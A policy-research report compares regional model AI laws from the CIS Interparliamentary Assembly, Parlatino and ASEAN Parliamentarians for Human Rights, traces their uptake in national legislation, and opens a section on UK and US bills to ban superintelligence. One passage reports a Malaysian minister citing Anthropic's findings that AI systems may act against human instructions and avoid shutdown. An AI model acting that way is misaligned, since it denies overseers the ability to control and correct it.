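| Kazakhstan's law, November 2025 | The functional ability to imitate human cognitive functions, with results comparable or superior to those of human intellectual activity |

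The Republic of Kazakhstan's *On Artificial Intelligence* (2025) defines AI using two phrases that also appear in the 2023 Recommendations: the imitation of cognitive functions, and results comparable to those of human intellectual activity. The match is too close to be a coincidence, but the phrases predate both the Recommendations and the model law. Russia's national AI strategy of 2019 defines AI in almost the same words. Kazakhstan's drafters could have taken them from the model law, the Recommendations or Russia.

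Kazakhstan's drafters also wrote a good deal themselves. The undated draft, Republic of Kazakhstan's *Об искусственном интеллекте*, treats AI as a kind of technology, whereas the text before the lower house in September 2025, Mazhilis' *Об искусственном интеллекте* (2025), has the "functional ability" wording that became law. Both versions mention machines that outperform people, which neither the 2023 Recommendations nor the outline does. The enacted law also begins with definitions of a "data library", meaning data organized for training AI models, and of its producer. The outline has a chapter on data, but none of its titles refers to data libraries.

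The shared principles are weak evidence that Kazakhstan copied from the model law. Human well-being, explainability and human control all appear in the 2023 Recommendations, and transparency and safety have been among the OECD's AI principles since 2019. A drafter in Kazakhstan could have taken all five from these sources without reading the model law. Kazakhstan may also have influenced the model law, because Kazakh experts commented on the Assembly's draft in 2024.

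Kazakhstan therefore probably wrote its own law using some common regional vocabulary, perhaps acquired partly through the Assembly. There is no sign that it enacted the model law as a whole.

### Kyrgyzstan, Russia, Belarus and Uzbekistan

Kyrgyzstan has included AI provisions in its broad Digital Code. IPA CIS says the Code takes into account eight of its model texts, including the AI law, but does not name a clause that came from that law. Kyrgyz law also requires the relevant parliamentary committees to consider model laws from interparliamentary organizations, though they need not recommend them. A model law therefore reaches legislators who could sponsor it even if no delegate takes it up.

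Russian legislators used the AI model law to prepare materials for parliamentary hearings, and a committee of the upper house considers it, among other texts, when improving digital legislation. Russia's own AI law takes a different approach. According to Interfax's *Russian Federation Council approves law on developing AI technologies* (2026), the upper house approved a law in July 2026 on "large foundational models", programs that have at least 1 billion parameters and perform many intellectual tasks at a level comparable to a person's.

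This parameter threshold is the nearest thing to a frontier threshold in the region, but it is very low and measures a model's size rather than the computing power used to train it. OpenAI's GPT-2 had 1.5 billion parameters in 2019. The law covers many small models as well as today's most capable ones, and it doesn't treat size as a sign of danger. Its stated aims include faster development and technological independence, and it creates categories of "sovereign" and "national" models that must process data in Russia and can receive state support. The government may restrict sensitive facilities, such as state information systems, to these models. That could keep foreign frontier models out of Russian government systems, but for reasons of sovereignty rather than safety. The outline of the CIS model law contains no similar threshold or categories.

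Belarus supplied the drafters, but IPA CIS records no use of the AI model law there. The CSTO Parliamentary Assembly, which belongs to a military alliance of several of the same states, has published its own recommendations on AI. According to these, Belarus's information law had no provisions specifically on AI, and the country's existing rule on AI came from a presidential decree that lets companies in its High-Tech Park work on AI under special rules.

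The Uzbek parliament checked its legislation against 42 of the Assembly's texts from 2023–2025 and reported uses in civil law, land law, defence, the environment and other fields, but not in AI. Armenia and Tajikistan didn't mention the model AI law either. Azerbaijan's parliament is not among the seven that sent information in 2026.

Some of these parliaments may still use the model law, since a year is a short time. But conditions were favourable, as Tereschenko and Tokolov found shortly before its adoption that no CIS country had comprehensive rules on AI, so the drafters were not competing with established laws.

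### How often earlier model laws became national law

The Assembly does not publish an enactment rate or, as UNCITRAL does, a list of the states that have enacted each text. Its annual report instead gives examples that parliaments chose to submit, some of them substantial. Tajikistan's civil code of 2022 kept the main institutions of the Assembly's model civil code of 1994–1996, and in 2025 the country passed a law on organic production that shares its title with a model law. Belarus reported that its lower house used about 30 model documents while preparing more than 20 laws, bills and other texts in 2023–2025. The Assembly also counted about 2,000 Russian court decisions that refer to its documents, although a court can cite a model law that no parliament has enacted.

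These figures can't be turned into a success rate. "Used" may mean that drafters copied an article, borrowed a definition, or read the text and wrote something else. Under the rules, a parliament that decides against a model law is asked to give its reasons, but the published summary lists only successes.

Some claimed matches don't fit the dates. The report describes a Kazakh law of March 2025 on military reserves as in harmony with a model law of 2000 and with its new edition, which the Assembly adopted eight months after the Kazakh law, in November 2025. Drafts can circulate early, and Uzbekistan reported that it often uses the Assembly's texts before adoption. But the similarity shows only that the texts agree, not that one influenced the other. The same caution applies to the sentence about Kazakhstan's AI law, which is stronger than most in the report but still comes from bodies that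 want the Assembly's work to look useful.

### Similar governments or a working network

CIS states might have produced similar laws without a parliamentary network. They inherited the same Soviet legal system, their lawyers read the same Russian-language literature, and in most of them a strong president dominates parliament. Rustami Emomali of Tajikistan, one of the speakers who led the delegations in April 2025, is the president's son. If these governments want similar things, their parliaments will pass similar laws, and the model law will appear influential even if it had no effect.

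Russia's position in the Assembly makes this more plausible. The annual report says that Russia leads the drafting of model laws and that Russian law often changes while the Assembly is preparing a model on the same subject. Committees of the State Duma, Russia's lower house, also work to make the model provisions match Russian law as closely as possible. Russian law can therefore be the source of a model law that later appears to have influenced Russia. The 2019 definition of AI followed roughly this route, from a Russian strategy to the Assembly's 2023 Recommendations and then, in part, to a Kazakh statute.

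However, similar governments should also have produced similar AI laws, and these governments have not. Kazakhstan passed a general law, Kyrgyzstan wrote AI into a digital code, and Russia chose to regulate and support large models. The laws share definitions and principles, which commit a legislature to little. Neither the network nor the similarity of the governments has led to common duties for AI developers.

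A clause that did not already appear in Russian policy or the OECD's principles would be a stronger test of the model law's influence. Compulsory insurance combined with absolute liability would be a good candidate, because a legislature is unlikely to arrive at that combination by chance. The Assembly's claim about Kazakhstan mentions neither and rests on terminology and principles, the parts of the model law that a legislature could most easily have found elsewhere.

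Even evidence that countries had copied the model law would not show whether legislators can act without their governments. In Belarus, presidential decrees and cabinet resolutions draw on the Assembly's texts, and in Tajikistan several bills based on model laws were awaiting the government's agreement in 2026. The Assembly routinely drafts and adopts model laws and has given some parliaments a reason to look at them. Governments still largely control the later steps, and they also help decide what the Assembly drafts.

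## The model law on AI of the Latin American and Caribbean Parliament

The Latin American and Caribbean Parliament (Parlatino) adopted a model law on AI in December 2024, four months before the CIS Assembly adopted its own. Legislators, academics and UNESCO specialists wrote the Parlatino law, while a government ministry and a state-controlled bank commented on the CIS text. The Parlatino law resembles a charter of rights more than a regulatory statute.

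### Parlatino and its model laws

Parlatino began in Lima and has had its seat in Panama since 2008. Its members are national parliaments, which send delegations of sitting legislators from both government and opposition parties. The aims of its founding treaty include economic and social development and respect for human rights.

Parlatino's model laws cover subjects from firearms to school meals. Its president, the Cuban deputy Rolando González Patricio, told its 60th-anniversary Assembly that it had produced more than 100 of them, according to the minutes, *XXXVIII Asamblea Ordinaria del Parlamento Latinoamericano y Caribeño* (2024). None of these laws binds a member state. Miguel Enrique Charbonet, another Cuban deputy and the AI law's main champion, described them as a reference that each parliament has to adapt to its own country, according to *XLI Reunión de la Comisión de Educación,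 Cultura, Ciencia, Tecnología y Comunicación* (2024).

Many legislators may not know the texts exist. At the anniversary Assembly, Ana Olivera, who presided over Uruguay's House of Representatives, said that Parlatino had to make itself better known, even inside its members' parliaments. González Patricio acknowledged dissatisfaction with Parlatino's communications and called the results of its committees uneven.

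### From neurorights to AI

The AI law grew out of earlier model laws on science. In 2022 Parlatino completed one on science, technology and innovation with help from UNESCO's regional science office in Montevideo. It then turned to a law on "neurorights", which are meant to protect the brain and mental privacy from new technology. Its drafters concluded that the two main threats to mental freedom were brain–computer interfaces and AI, according to Parlatino's *Ley Modelo de Inteligencia Artificial para América Latina y el Caribe*.

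In June 2023 four committees heard an official from Panama's government innovation authority explain why AI needed a legal framework. That September the education and science committee, whose members were in Montevideo for a world summit of parliamentary committees on the future, unanimously decided to write one. The summit's declaration warned that AI might come to make decisions autonomously and perform any intellectual task a human can.

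The drafting team had nine members, none of them a minister or regulator. Charbonet and Rodrigo Goñi, of Uruguay, were the only legislators. The others included two UNESCO science specialists, the holder of a UNESCO chair, a computer scientist from Panama and a quantum physicist who had founded a space company. One member, Verónica Violant Holz of the University of Barcelona, directs an observatory on teaching children in hospital, which probably explains why the law has clauses on AI lessons in hospitals and on sick children's right to education.

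On 7 March 2024 Charbonet and Ramiro Gutiérrez, of Argentina, presented the draft to a joint session of the committees on education, security and health. The discussion, summarized in Parlatino's *XL Reunión de la Comisión de Educación, Cultura, Ciencia, Tecnología y Comunicación* (2024), was mostly about particular harms. An Ecuadorian member said people had used AI to attack politicians in her country. A senator from Aruba asked how the law dealt with weapons. Goñi wanted criminal penalties for fake messages and images that damage people's reputations or the democratic process. A senator from Curaçao pointed out that AI would become a source of discrimination for people without internet access.

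Members had until 30 April to comment. The drafters must have kept working after the March session, because the finished law cites the version of the EU AI Act that the European Parliament passed on 13 March.

Parlatino then held a conference on AI in Panama, which ended on 4 July 2024 with a *Declaración*. In it, the legislators called for an international convention on AI and for each country in the region to have its own rules, including ways to prevent, detect or suspend systems whose dangers are unacceptable. They did not mention the model law, though the draft was already four months old, and the law they later adopted contains no power to suspend a system.

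### The vote of 5 December 2024

Parlatino's plenary Assembly approved the law unanimously on 5 December 2024. (The closing lines of the minutes give the year as 2025, evidently by mistake.) Twenty member parliaments were represented. Charbonet presented the text, and the minutes record no debate on it. The same morning the Assembly also dealt with the accounts, elected its leadership and approved four other model laws, a resolution and several declarations, finishing by noon.

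Members disagreed on other matters. Three Chilean deputies had voted against the new leadership earlier that day, and Chilean legislators had asked Parlatino to suspend Venezuela's parliament. Nobody opposed the AI law, which suggests that members expected it to cause them few problems at home.

### What the articles provide

The law has 13 articles and a long "conceptual note" on intelligence and ethics, which Article 2 makes an inseparable part of the law. The note defines AI as a machine's ability to show the same capabilities as human beings, such as reasoning, learning, creativity and planning, a definition it takes from a 2021 seminar.

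Article 5, on principles and rights, is by far the most detailed. It reproduces 16 rights from a declaration on human rights in digital environments that the University of Deusto, in Bilbao, published in 2018. Most of them are about the internet, such as the right to disconnect, the right to decide what happens to one's accounts after death, and the right to a secure network. Two deal directly with automated decisions:

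- People may learn the logic behind decisions that rely on algorithms and their possible consequences.
- A human must be able to review any automated decision that affects rights and freedoms.

The drafters added four rights of their own, on compensation, out-of-court settlement, respect for a gender perspective, and protection against biased algorithms. They also recommended that countries protect neurorights.

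Each country chooses its own competent authority under Article 6, and Article 7 lists what that authority should do. Much of the list is promotional, such as putting AI into development plans, teaching it in schools, training officials and encouraging the anonymization of data. A shorter regulatory part lets the authority punish infractions and issue rules to guarantee the "correct" use of AI. The model law does not define any infractions or set any penalties, so a legislature would have to write both. The drafting is also unfinished in places, since the numbering jumps from 7.5 to 7.7 and the last item has no main clause.

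Article 9 gives people a fast court action against any public body or private party that unlawfully harms or threatens their rights, if no better remedy exists. This is the most usable provision in the text because it does not depend on the authority. Article 10 promises full compensation for damage from AI used without consent or proper information. Article 5 gives a broader right to compensation for any damage the victim did not cause. Neither article specifies whether the developer, the company using the system or the state must pay. The CIS drafters, by contrast, planned articles on joint liability and compulsory insurance.

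The law has no list of banned or high-risk uses. In March 2024 Charbonet told the senator from Aruba that it covered military AI, but the adopted articles do not mention weapons. Weapons appear only in the background section and in a list of principles in the conceptual note. The law also omits the penalties Goñi proposed for fakes, although he was one of the drafters.

### Frontier models

None of the articles is about frontier AI. They do not mention general-purpose models or computing power, and they do not require developers to test models before release. Generative AI appears once, in a list of developments that the authority should follow.

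The conceptual note comes closer because it includes the 23 Asilomar Principles, which AI researchers and others drew up at a 2017 conference in California. Under these principles, people must plan for catastrophic and existential risks from AI and reduce them in proportion to their expected impact. Systems that can rapidly improve or copy themselves must be subject to strict safety and control measures, and superintelligence should serve all of humanity rather than one state or organization.

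The note is formally part of the law, so a country that enacted the whole document would have a principle on self-improving AI in its statutes. Article 5 also names the Asilomar Principles as one of the law's foundations. A determined regulator could perhaps base rules on this. But a developer could not tell from the text whether the principle covered its model or what "strict" measures it had to take, and the law sets no penalty for failing to take them.

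The drafters deliberately relied on principles. Alfredo Jiménez Barros, Parlatino's technical coordinator and a member of the team, explained at a meeting in December 2024 that they knew the technology's uses were still largely unknown, so they turned to ethics to make the law cover any new application that respected its ethical conditions. Such a rule does not go out of date as a compute threshold does, but it is difficult to apply. At the same meeting, Sebastián Sabini, a Uruguayan senator, said that legislating on ethics was hard, and the team's computer scientist, Víctor López Cabrera, said that ideas of good and evil differ between cultures. Jiménez answered that the drafters distinguished ethics, whose values hold in every time and culture, from morality, which is relative. Even if he is right, a company still needs to know which values a court would enforce and how.

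The drafters may also have thought that very capable AI was far away, which would have given them little reason to write separate rules for frontier models. In March 2024 López Cabrera described ChatGPT as a probabilistic repeater of words and said that superintelligence was not expected until 2100 or 2150. Parlatino does not attribute this view to the rest of the team, and the Montevideo summit had taken the prospect of human-level AI more seriously.

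### The Mercosur Parliament's recommendation

Another regional parliament, the Mercosur Parliament (Parlasur), has explicitly used the model law. Mercosur is a South American trade bloc whose members include Argentina, Brazil, Paraguay and Uruguay. Parlasur delegates attended the Assembly that adopted the law, and one of them, Rodolfo Guido Eiben, said there that leaving AI unregulated was dangerous. On 27 April 2026 Parlasur adopted a recommendation on the ethical and responsible use of AI, *Uso ético y responsable de la inteligencia artificial* (2026).

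The recommendation cites the model law as the source of its list of five ethical challenges: bias, transparency, privacy, effects on jobs, and responsibility for what autonomous systems do. Some of its articles also borrow from the model law without acknowledgement. Article 5.2, under which each state defines its competent authority according to its constitutional and institutional structure, repeats Article 6 of the model law almost word for word. The two texts' articles on AI in education end with similar phrases.

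Parlasur left out the 16 digital rights and built its text around ten principles from UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics, which it cites directly. It also went further than the model law in places, calling for states and developers to monitor AI systems throughout their life and for humans to make the final decisions on diagnosis and treatment. Like the model law, the text has no category for frontier models.

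The recommendation shares wording with the model law and names it as a source, so this is real uptake. But it went to the Common Market Council, which is made up of ministers, and does not bind them. Legislators in one regional body have passed the text to legislators in another, who have passed parts of it to governments.

A national bill that drew on the model law without naming it would be hard to recognize, because so much of the text comes from elsewhere:

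| Part of the model law | Where it came from |
|---|---|
| Definition of AI | A Chilean senator's presentation at a 2021 seminar |
| 16 of the rights in Article 5 | University of Deusto declaration, 2018, supplemented by European Commission ethics guidelines |
| Values and principles in the note | UNESCO's recommendation and the Asilomar Principles |
| Parts of the authority's functions | Parlatino's model laws on science and neurorights |
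| Codes of conduct to protect vulnerable groups | EU AI Act |
| The five ethical challenges | A 2023 blog post by Pablo Huet on the website OpenWebinars |
| Explanation of "weak" and "strong" AI | ChatGPT, which a footnote credits |

The passage that Parlasur attributes to the model law is thus a quotation from a blog post. A national bill that contains UNESCO's principles or the Deusto rights could easily have taken them from the originals. The rights that the drafters added would be better evidence that a bill drew on the model law, especially the right to out-of-court settlement in which humans decide.

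### The stronger influence of the EU AI Act

Latin American legislators who want to regulate AI can also copy the EU AI Act. In June 2025, researchers at CELE, a centre for the study of freedom of expression at the University of Palermo in Buenos Aires, set out to identify the competing regulatory models and whether Latin America had replicated any of them (González Mama, Pérez Aledda and Palacios, 2025, *Gobernanza global de la IA*). They included regulations and bills from the United Nations, other international forums, regions and individual countries that explicitly set a framework for developing, researching or using AI. They aimed for breadth but did not claim to be exhaustive, because new proposals kept appearing.

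The researchers found a clear trend toward risk-based rules. Many of these sort AI systems by how dangerous they are, ban some uses and attach duties to others. The rules usually include human rights but give them second place. The researchers did not find a dominant model, but they expected the first binding laws of this type to have a decisive influence on later ones. They identified the EU Act as the first binding general law on AI.

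González Mama and colleagues drew on the "Brussels effect", the legal scholar Anu Bradford's term for the EU's ability to set rules for the rest of the world. Other states may imitate the EU's AI Act, as they did its data protection law, or companies that have to follow the Act in Europe may apply the same standards in other markets. They presented this as likely but did not measure it. They also cited an estimate that Latin America had contributed only 5% of the world's AI norms, so the region has mostly received regulatory models from elsewhere.

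Parlatino's law centres on rights and ethics and has no tiers of risk, an approach that was losing ground. Its drafters still borrowed one of the mildest parts of the EU Act, its codes of conduct. Article 7.16 asks authorities to promote codes that protect vulnerable people. In the EU such codes are voluntary and mainly concern systems that pose no significant risk. The drafters left out the EU Act's bans, its duties for high-risk systems and its chapter on general-purpose models.

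The timing also makes the EU Act a more likely influence than Parlatino's model in Brazil, Chile and Peru. Peru passed its AI law in July 2023, two months before Parlatino's committee decided to write a model. Brazil's main bill was introduced earlier that year, and the Senate passed it in the same month as Parlatino's vote. Chile's government introduced its bill in May 2024, when Parlatino had only a draft. All three countries could consult the European Commission's 2021 proposal from the start. The Inter-Parliamentary Union credits the EU with influence in all three, and UNESCO as well in Chile.

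UNESCO staff helped write Parlatino's law, and UNESCO's principles appear throughout the note, so a Chilean clause on human oversight could resemble the model law only because both drew on UNESCO. A risk tier or a list of banned uses in any of the three countries cannot have come from Parlatino, because its law has neither.

The model law could still influence amendments to the Brazilian and Chilean bills, which reached Brazil's Chamber of Deputies and Chile's Senate after Parlatino's vote. Chile has the closer connection to Parlatino's work, because its legislators attended both the March session and the Assembly. The list of legislators at the March session includes nobody from Brazil or Peru. Peru sent several members to the Assembly in December, but the minutes list only one Brazilian delegate, Laura Carneiro.

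## The model legislation of ASEAN Parliamentarians for Human Rights

ASEAN Parliamentarians for Human Rights (APHR) published a model law on AI on 27 February 2026. Unlike the CIS Assembly and Parlatino, APHR is not based on a treaty, and its members join as individuals, as they do in Parliamentarians for Global Action. It is named after the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN), a bloc of 11 states, but ASEAN's governments do not run it.

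### An association of individual legislators

Legislators from at least six countries founded APHR in June 2013, according to APHR's *About Us*. It admits current and former parliamentarians and has more than 100 members, some of them outspoken opposition politicians. Its chair, Mercy Barends, is a member of the Indonesian parliament. Its co-chair, Charles Santiago, is a former member of the Malaysian parliament, so he can't introduce a bill himself.

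According to APHR's *Become a Member*, members should attend events, uphold the association's values and support human rights by signing statements or speaking in public or in parliament, but they have no duty to introduce bills. APHR has mostly been a campaigning body, and Santiago acknowledged in APHR's *ASEAN lawmakers commit to ‘thought leader’ stance amid democratic decline* (2025) that people knew it as "an advocacy NGO". It still works largely by letters and meetings. Malaysiakini's *APHR urges Philippines to keep Myanmar junta chief out of Asean summit* reports that a delegation went to Manila before the November 2026 summit to ask the Philippine government to keep Myanmar's military leader out.

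Southeast Asia also has an official parliamentary body, the ASEAN Inter-Parliamentary Assembly. Ferdinand Hernandez, a senior deputy speaker of the Philippine House, said in Daily Tribune's *Hernandez* (2026) that its resolutions on AI would be "patterned on what transpires in ASEAN", with legislation to follow if needed. Under this approach, the assembly waits for governments to act first, which APHR doesn't have to do.

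### Who wrote the model law

At an APHR forum in Manila in December 2025, members resolved to set up a working group on AI and digital rights. They also planned to lobby ASEAN's intergovernmental human rights body for a resolution on the subject. Less than three months later, APHR had a complete draft act with a legislative commentary, though it may have started writing before the forum.

APHR does not name an author for its model legislation. In its launch announcement, *AI & Human Rights* (2026), APHR thanks its member lawmakers for "insightful contributions and timely reviews", which suggests that they commented on a text that staff or consultants had written. Two civil society partners, the free-expression organization Article 19 and the SIGLA Research Center, gave technical advice. The Canada Fund for Local Initiatives, a Canadian government small-grants programme, supported the project.

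The announcement does not mention a vote. The members approved a working group in December, but APHR does not credit that group with the text. Nobody outside the association can tell how many members support a given clause or whether any objected.

### Bans, elections, remedies and oversight

APHR summarizes the act by chapter. The toughest chapter bans four practices: social scoring, "untargeted scraping", predictive policing and abusive biometric surveillance. Police forces use predictive policing and biometric surveillance, and worries about social scoring are usually about governments too. The word "abusive" implies that some biometric surveillance would stay lawful.

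The model legislation also regulates high-risk systems, the tier below those it bans. It requires a fundamental rights impact assessment, which is a study of whom a system could harm and how, and includes rules to reduce bias. It also protects workers from intrusive management by algorithm, with separate safeguards for people who work through platforms.

APHR cites deepfakes and the undermining of elections among its reasons for the law. Its summary lists provisions to protect elections, civic space and survivors of gender-based violence that involves technology, but no separate chapter on deepfakes. Any rules on deepfakes would fit best in those provisions.

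People affected by automated decisions could ask for a meaningful explanation, complain and seek redress. Groups could also seek redress collectively, which matters when no single victim has lost enough to justify a lawsuit. An independent National AI Oversight Body would supervise the system, and the act would protect whistleblowers and provide for liability and penalties. Parlatino, by contrast, left each country to set the penalties its authority could impose.

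### Developers, users and severe risks

Most of these rules concern who deploys an AI system, for what purpose and with what effect on people, but the act also applies to developers. It covers foreign systems whose outputs affect people inside the country, so a company in California could not escape it simply by having no local office. Rules on bias and liability could also apply to whoever built a system, although APHR's summary does not divide these duties between the builder and the user. Under the EU AI Act, which the drafters had in mind, certain users must carry out the equivalent impact assessment, mainly public bodies and companies that provide public services.

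The ban on untargeted scraping could be the provision that affects frontier developers most, depending on its breadth. The EU's version covers only scraping facial images to build facial recognition databases. A ban on all untargeted scraping would affect nearly every developer of general-purpose models, since they train on huge amounts of web text. APHR lists the ban alongside social scoring and biometric surveillance, so the narrow reading is more likely.

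APHR's summary does not mention general-purpose models, computing power, testing for dangerous capabilities or the loss of human control. APHR says it designed the act to work alongside the principles of the EU AI Act, but the summary includes no equivalent of the EU's duties for models with systemic risk. A developer could train an extremely capable model, keep it for internal use and have no evident obligations until someone deployed it in a way that affected people in the country.

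This emphasis makes sense because Southeast Asian countries mostly use models that companies elsewhere have built. Ferrer and Tupaz (2026), in *From principles to practice*, call the Philippines "downstream". A legislator in Manila or Jakarta has far more influence over a local police force's facial recognition than over a training run in another country. But a severe failure of a frontier model could affect downstream countries as well, and a bank or ministry is unlikely to catch one through a rights impact assessment.

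Malaysia's government has spoken about such risks more directly. In October 2026 Digital Minister Gobind Singh Deo told parliament that the government recognized the danger, reported by Anthropic, of AI systems that act against human instructions and avoid being shut down (Astro Awani, *RUU Tadbir Urus AI tangani risiko autonomi, penyalahgunaan identiti*). Earlier that month he had said that more capable or autonomous systems needed stronger safety controls, testing, monitoring and human oversight before wider use (Lianhe Zaobao, *马国拟明年初提呈AI法案 砂推介首款自研AI晶片*, 2026). He gave no technical threshold in the reported remarks, so it is unclear which models he meant.

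### What national governments did

APHR does not appear to have announced that any member has introduced the model law. Meanwhile, governments in the region have been writing their own laws.

| Text | Origin | Position in late 2026 | Some of its main rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| APHR model law | Association of legislators | Published in February 2026; no reported introduction | Four banned practices, rights impact assessments, independent oversight body |
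| Vietnam's AI law | Government | In force since 1 March 2026 | Human oversight, stricter duties for riskier systems |
| Malaysia's AI Governance Bill | Government | Not yet in parliament | Ban on AI intended to cause harm, duty of care, incident reporting |
| Thailand's draft AI Act | Government agency | Public consultation held in July and August | Ban on subliminal manipulation, strict liability, marking of AI content |
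| Philippine House Bills 2827 and 3195 | Individual legislators | Filed in the House | Five rights for every Filipino |
| ASEAN's AI guide | ASEAN governments | Voluntary | Three risk levels, no banned uses |

The model law can't have shaped Vietnam's AI law, which the National Assembly passed in December 2025, before APHR had published anything. *Vietnam AI law takes effect, first in South-East Asia* (The Star, 2026) compares the Vietnamese law with the EU AI Act. APHR also had no obvious route into Vietnamese lawmaking, since the members at its December forum came from six other countries. On the day the model law came out, the Computer and Communications Industry Association, whose members include Amazon, Apple and Google, asked Vietnam for an 18-month moratorium, according to *If AI Rules Must Wait, Southeast Asia Should Set the Terms* (Kashyap, 2026). Vietnam's law took effect two days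 later, but it gives systems already in use 12 months to comply, or 18 in health care, education and finance.

Malaysia's bill also comes from the government. According to Malay Mail's *Deputy minister* (2026), the government had gathered 170 experts, including people from civil society, in seven working groups since January 2025. The bill is meant to replace voluntary guidelines from 2024 with enforceable duties (Rahmat Lim & Partners, 2026). The July 2026 consultation paper proposes prohibiting only systems that someone develops or deploys with intent to cause harm (Baker McKenzie, *Malaysia public consultation on the AI Governance Bill*, 2026). Systems that merely create a risk of harm would count as high-risk and need assessment, documentation and human oversight.

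This differs greatly from APHR's approach. A police force that buys a predictive policing system normally intends to prevent crime. APHR would ban the system anyway, whereas the Malaysian proposal would probably allow it under conditions. The Malaysian list of harms includes unlawful deprivation of constitutional liberties, but a court would have to find the deprivation unlawful.

The Malaysian bill has since gained a provision to create a system for reporting AI incidents, according to Xinhua's *Malaysia considering measures, response mechanism for high-risk AI, says official* (2026). The article, published in November, also reported that the government was developing an AI Safety Institute to test systems and write standards. A country would need something like both to supervise frontier models.

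Thailand's Electronic Transactions Development Agency released its draft in July 2026. According to Mondaq's *Thailand Releases New Draft Artificial Intelligence Act* (2026), the draft also covers foreign systems and would require their providers to appoint a local representative, against whom the regulator could take action. Developers of image, audio and video generators would have to embed machine-readable marks, and people who publish AI-generated election content would have to disclose it. The draft exempts research and development before release, so it would not cover risks that arise while a developer trains or tests a frontier model.

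The Thai draft also leaves additional bans to a committee that will be responsible for national AI planning, so the same body would promote the technology and prohibit parts of it. APHR's independent oversight body is meant to avoid this conflict. Thai Examiner's *Digital Economy minister presses ahead with AI law* (2026) describes Thai officials' concern that the legislation might deter foreign investment.

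Indonesia has chosen to regulate AI through the executive. Mondaq's *Indonesian Ethics On Artificial Intelligence* describes a draft presidential regulation, dated a month before APHR's publication, that treats social scoring and some real-time facial recognition as unacceptable, much like two of APHR's bans. A presidential regulation does not need a vote in parliament, so Barends and her colleagues would have little formal say in it.

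Legislators are most likely to introduce the model law in the Philippines, where members of Congress regularly file their own AI bills. House Bills 2827 and 3195, which Ferrer and Tupaz discuss, list rights that overlap with APHR's interests. The House numbers bills in the order members file them, so these low numbers suggest that both date from 2025, before APHR's text existed. There is no sign that later versions borrowed from it. The national Commission on Human Rights has urged legislators to merge the pending AI bills into one, according to Newsbytes.PH (2026), which could give APHR's members a chance to add clauses. President Marcos has created a National AI Council by executive order.

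### ASEAN's voluntary guide

ASEAN's governments agreed on the ASEAN Guide on AI Governance and Ethics (2024) two years before APHR agreed on its model law. The guide sets out principles, recommendations for governments and a template for assessing risk. It sorts systems into low, medium and high risk by how likely and how serious the harm would be. But One Asia Lawyers (2026) point out that it lacks two main features of the EU AI Act: outright bans and a definition of which systems count as high-risk. APHR's model law includes bans and would bind companies and public bodies if a country enacted it.

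The guide is closer to a manual than a model law. ASEAN (2025) followed it with a roadmap to 2030 that offers "actionable steps for lawmakers, policymakers, and regulators", but a legislator still couldn't introduce either text as a bill. Trajano (2025) cited election deepfakes in urging ASEAN to consider binding rules, while acknowledging that it is an intergovernmental body whose members keep their sovereignty. The Philippines once planned to pursue such rules as ASEAN chair in 2026. In BusinessWorld's *Philippines to propose ASEAN AI regulatory framework, House speaker says*, Martin Romualdez promised a regional legal framework built on Philippine draft legislation as a "gift" to ASEAN. Ministers instead signed an agreement on the digital economy in Manila in November 2026.

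The guide may nevertheless have influenced national laws more than its weak legal status suggests. *Liu on AI Governance in ASEAN* (Solum, 2026) reproduces the abstract of a forthcoming article in which the legal scholar Han-Wei Liu compares Vietnam, Thailand, Malaysia and Singapore. Liu found that ASEAN's guides set a voluntary minimum close to the OECD and UNESCO principles. The four countries agree on those principles but differ sharply on scope, risk categories, institutions and liability, and none reproduces the EU framework. Liu sees this as ASEAN working largely as its members intended. If so, governments have little demand for a uniform regional statute, even one drafted by their own legislators.

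*Civil society pushes for rights-based digital future in ASEAN* (Nacional, 2026) reports that five organizations, including Access Now and Oxfam, reviewed ASEAN's digital policy documents and found that they overemphasize economic efficiency and offer limited protection of rights. The organizations published their review three weeks before APHR published its model law, which addresses the same gap in rights protection.

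### Speed and authority

APHR could write its model legislation quickly because it is an association of individuals, with no parliaments to consult or ministries to satisfy, and because it could adapt ideas that the EU had already turned into law. The CIS Assembly, by comparison, needed almost two years to get from a drafting contract to a vote. ASEAN's digital economy agreement took 14 rounds of talks that began in September 2023, according to Biometric Update's *Civil society groups question ASEAN's digital economy pact*.

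APHR could also propose rules that governments dislike. A ban on predictive policing would face resistance in an assembly where delegations from governing parties vote, because their countries' police might use the technology. APHR's members could back a ban without asking their party leaders, and those who disagreed could ignore the text.

The model law loses most of its authority because of that freedom. CIS parliaments are supposed to report what they have done with a model law, but Southeast Asian parliaments don't have to respond to APHR or consider its text in committee. Ministers can treat it as one more submission from a campaign group. Many of the members who might introduce it sit in opposition, where a private member's bill has little chance of passing.

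Amendments to government bills are a more promising route, and APHR offers its articles as "plug-and-play clauses" for this use. The next opportunity is in Malaysia, where the government expects to introduce its bill early in 2027, according to The Star's *Gobind* (2026). If legislators added a requirement for rights impact assessments, they would be as likely to have taken it from the EU as from APHR. Adding both a chapter on algorithmic management and provisions for survivors of gender-based violence would be better evidence that a legislator had used the model law.

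## The bills to ban superintelligence in the United Kingdom and the United States

APHR published its model law first and has not yet found a sponsor. ControlAI, a campaign group with a small staff in London, spent more than a year recruiting British legislators before one of them introduced its bill. On 8 September 2026 the Labour MP Alex Sobel presented the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill in the House of Commons. Fifteen days later Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in the US Congress. Unlike the networks' model laws, these two bills deal almost entirely with the most capable AI.

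### How ControlAI recruits legislators

Andrea Miotti founded and runs ControlAI. Its staff write to legislators they have never met, brief them privately on the risk that superintelligence could cause human extinction, and ask them to sign a statement. They then press signatories to speak publicly and act in parliament. *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat* (Ahmed, 2026) describes Luciana Berger, a former Labour MP who now sits in the House of Lords, as leading the effort through the group.

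Signatories of ControlAI's British *Campaign Statement* accept that specialised AI is good for growth and public services and warn that superintelligent systems would compromise national and global security. They ask the government to keep its promise of binding regulation on the most powerful AI systems. They do not ask for a ban, so a signature is not evidence of support for the bill that followed.

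ControlAI began approaching British legislators in December 2024 with no contacts in Parliament. By 5 May 2026 its campaign had 125 signatories, 93 in the Commons or the Lords and 32 in the devolved legislatures, according to lgonza's Effective Altruism Forum assessment, *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach*. Staff had held more than 160 meetings. About half of the politicians they briefed who did not already support the campaign signed afterwards.

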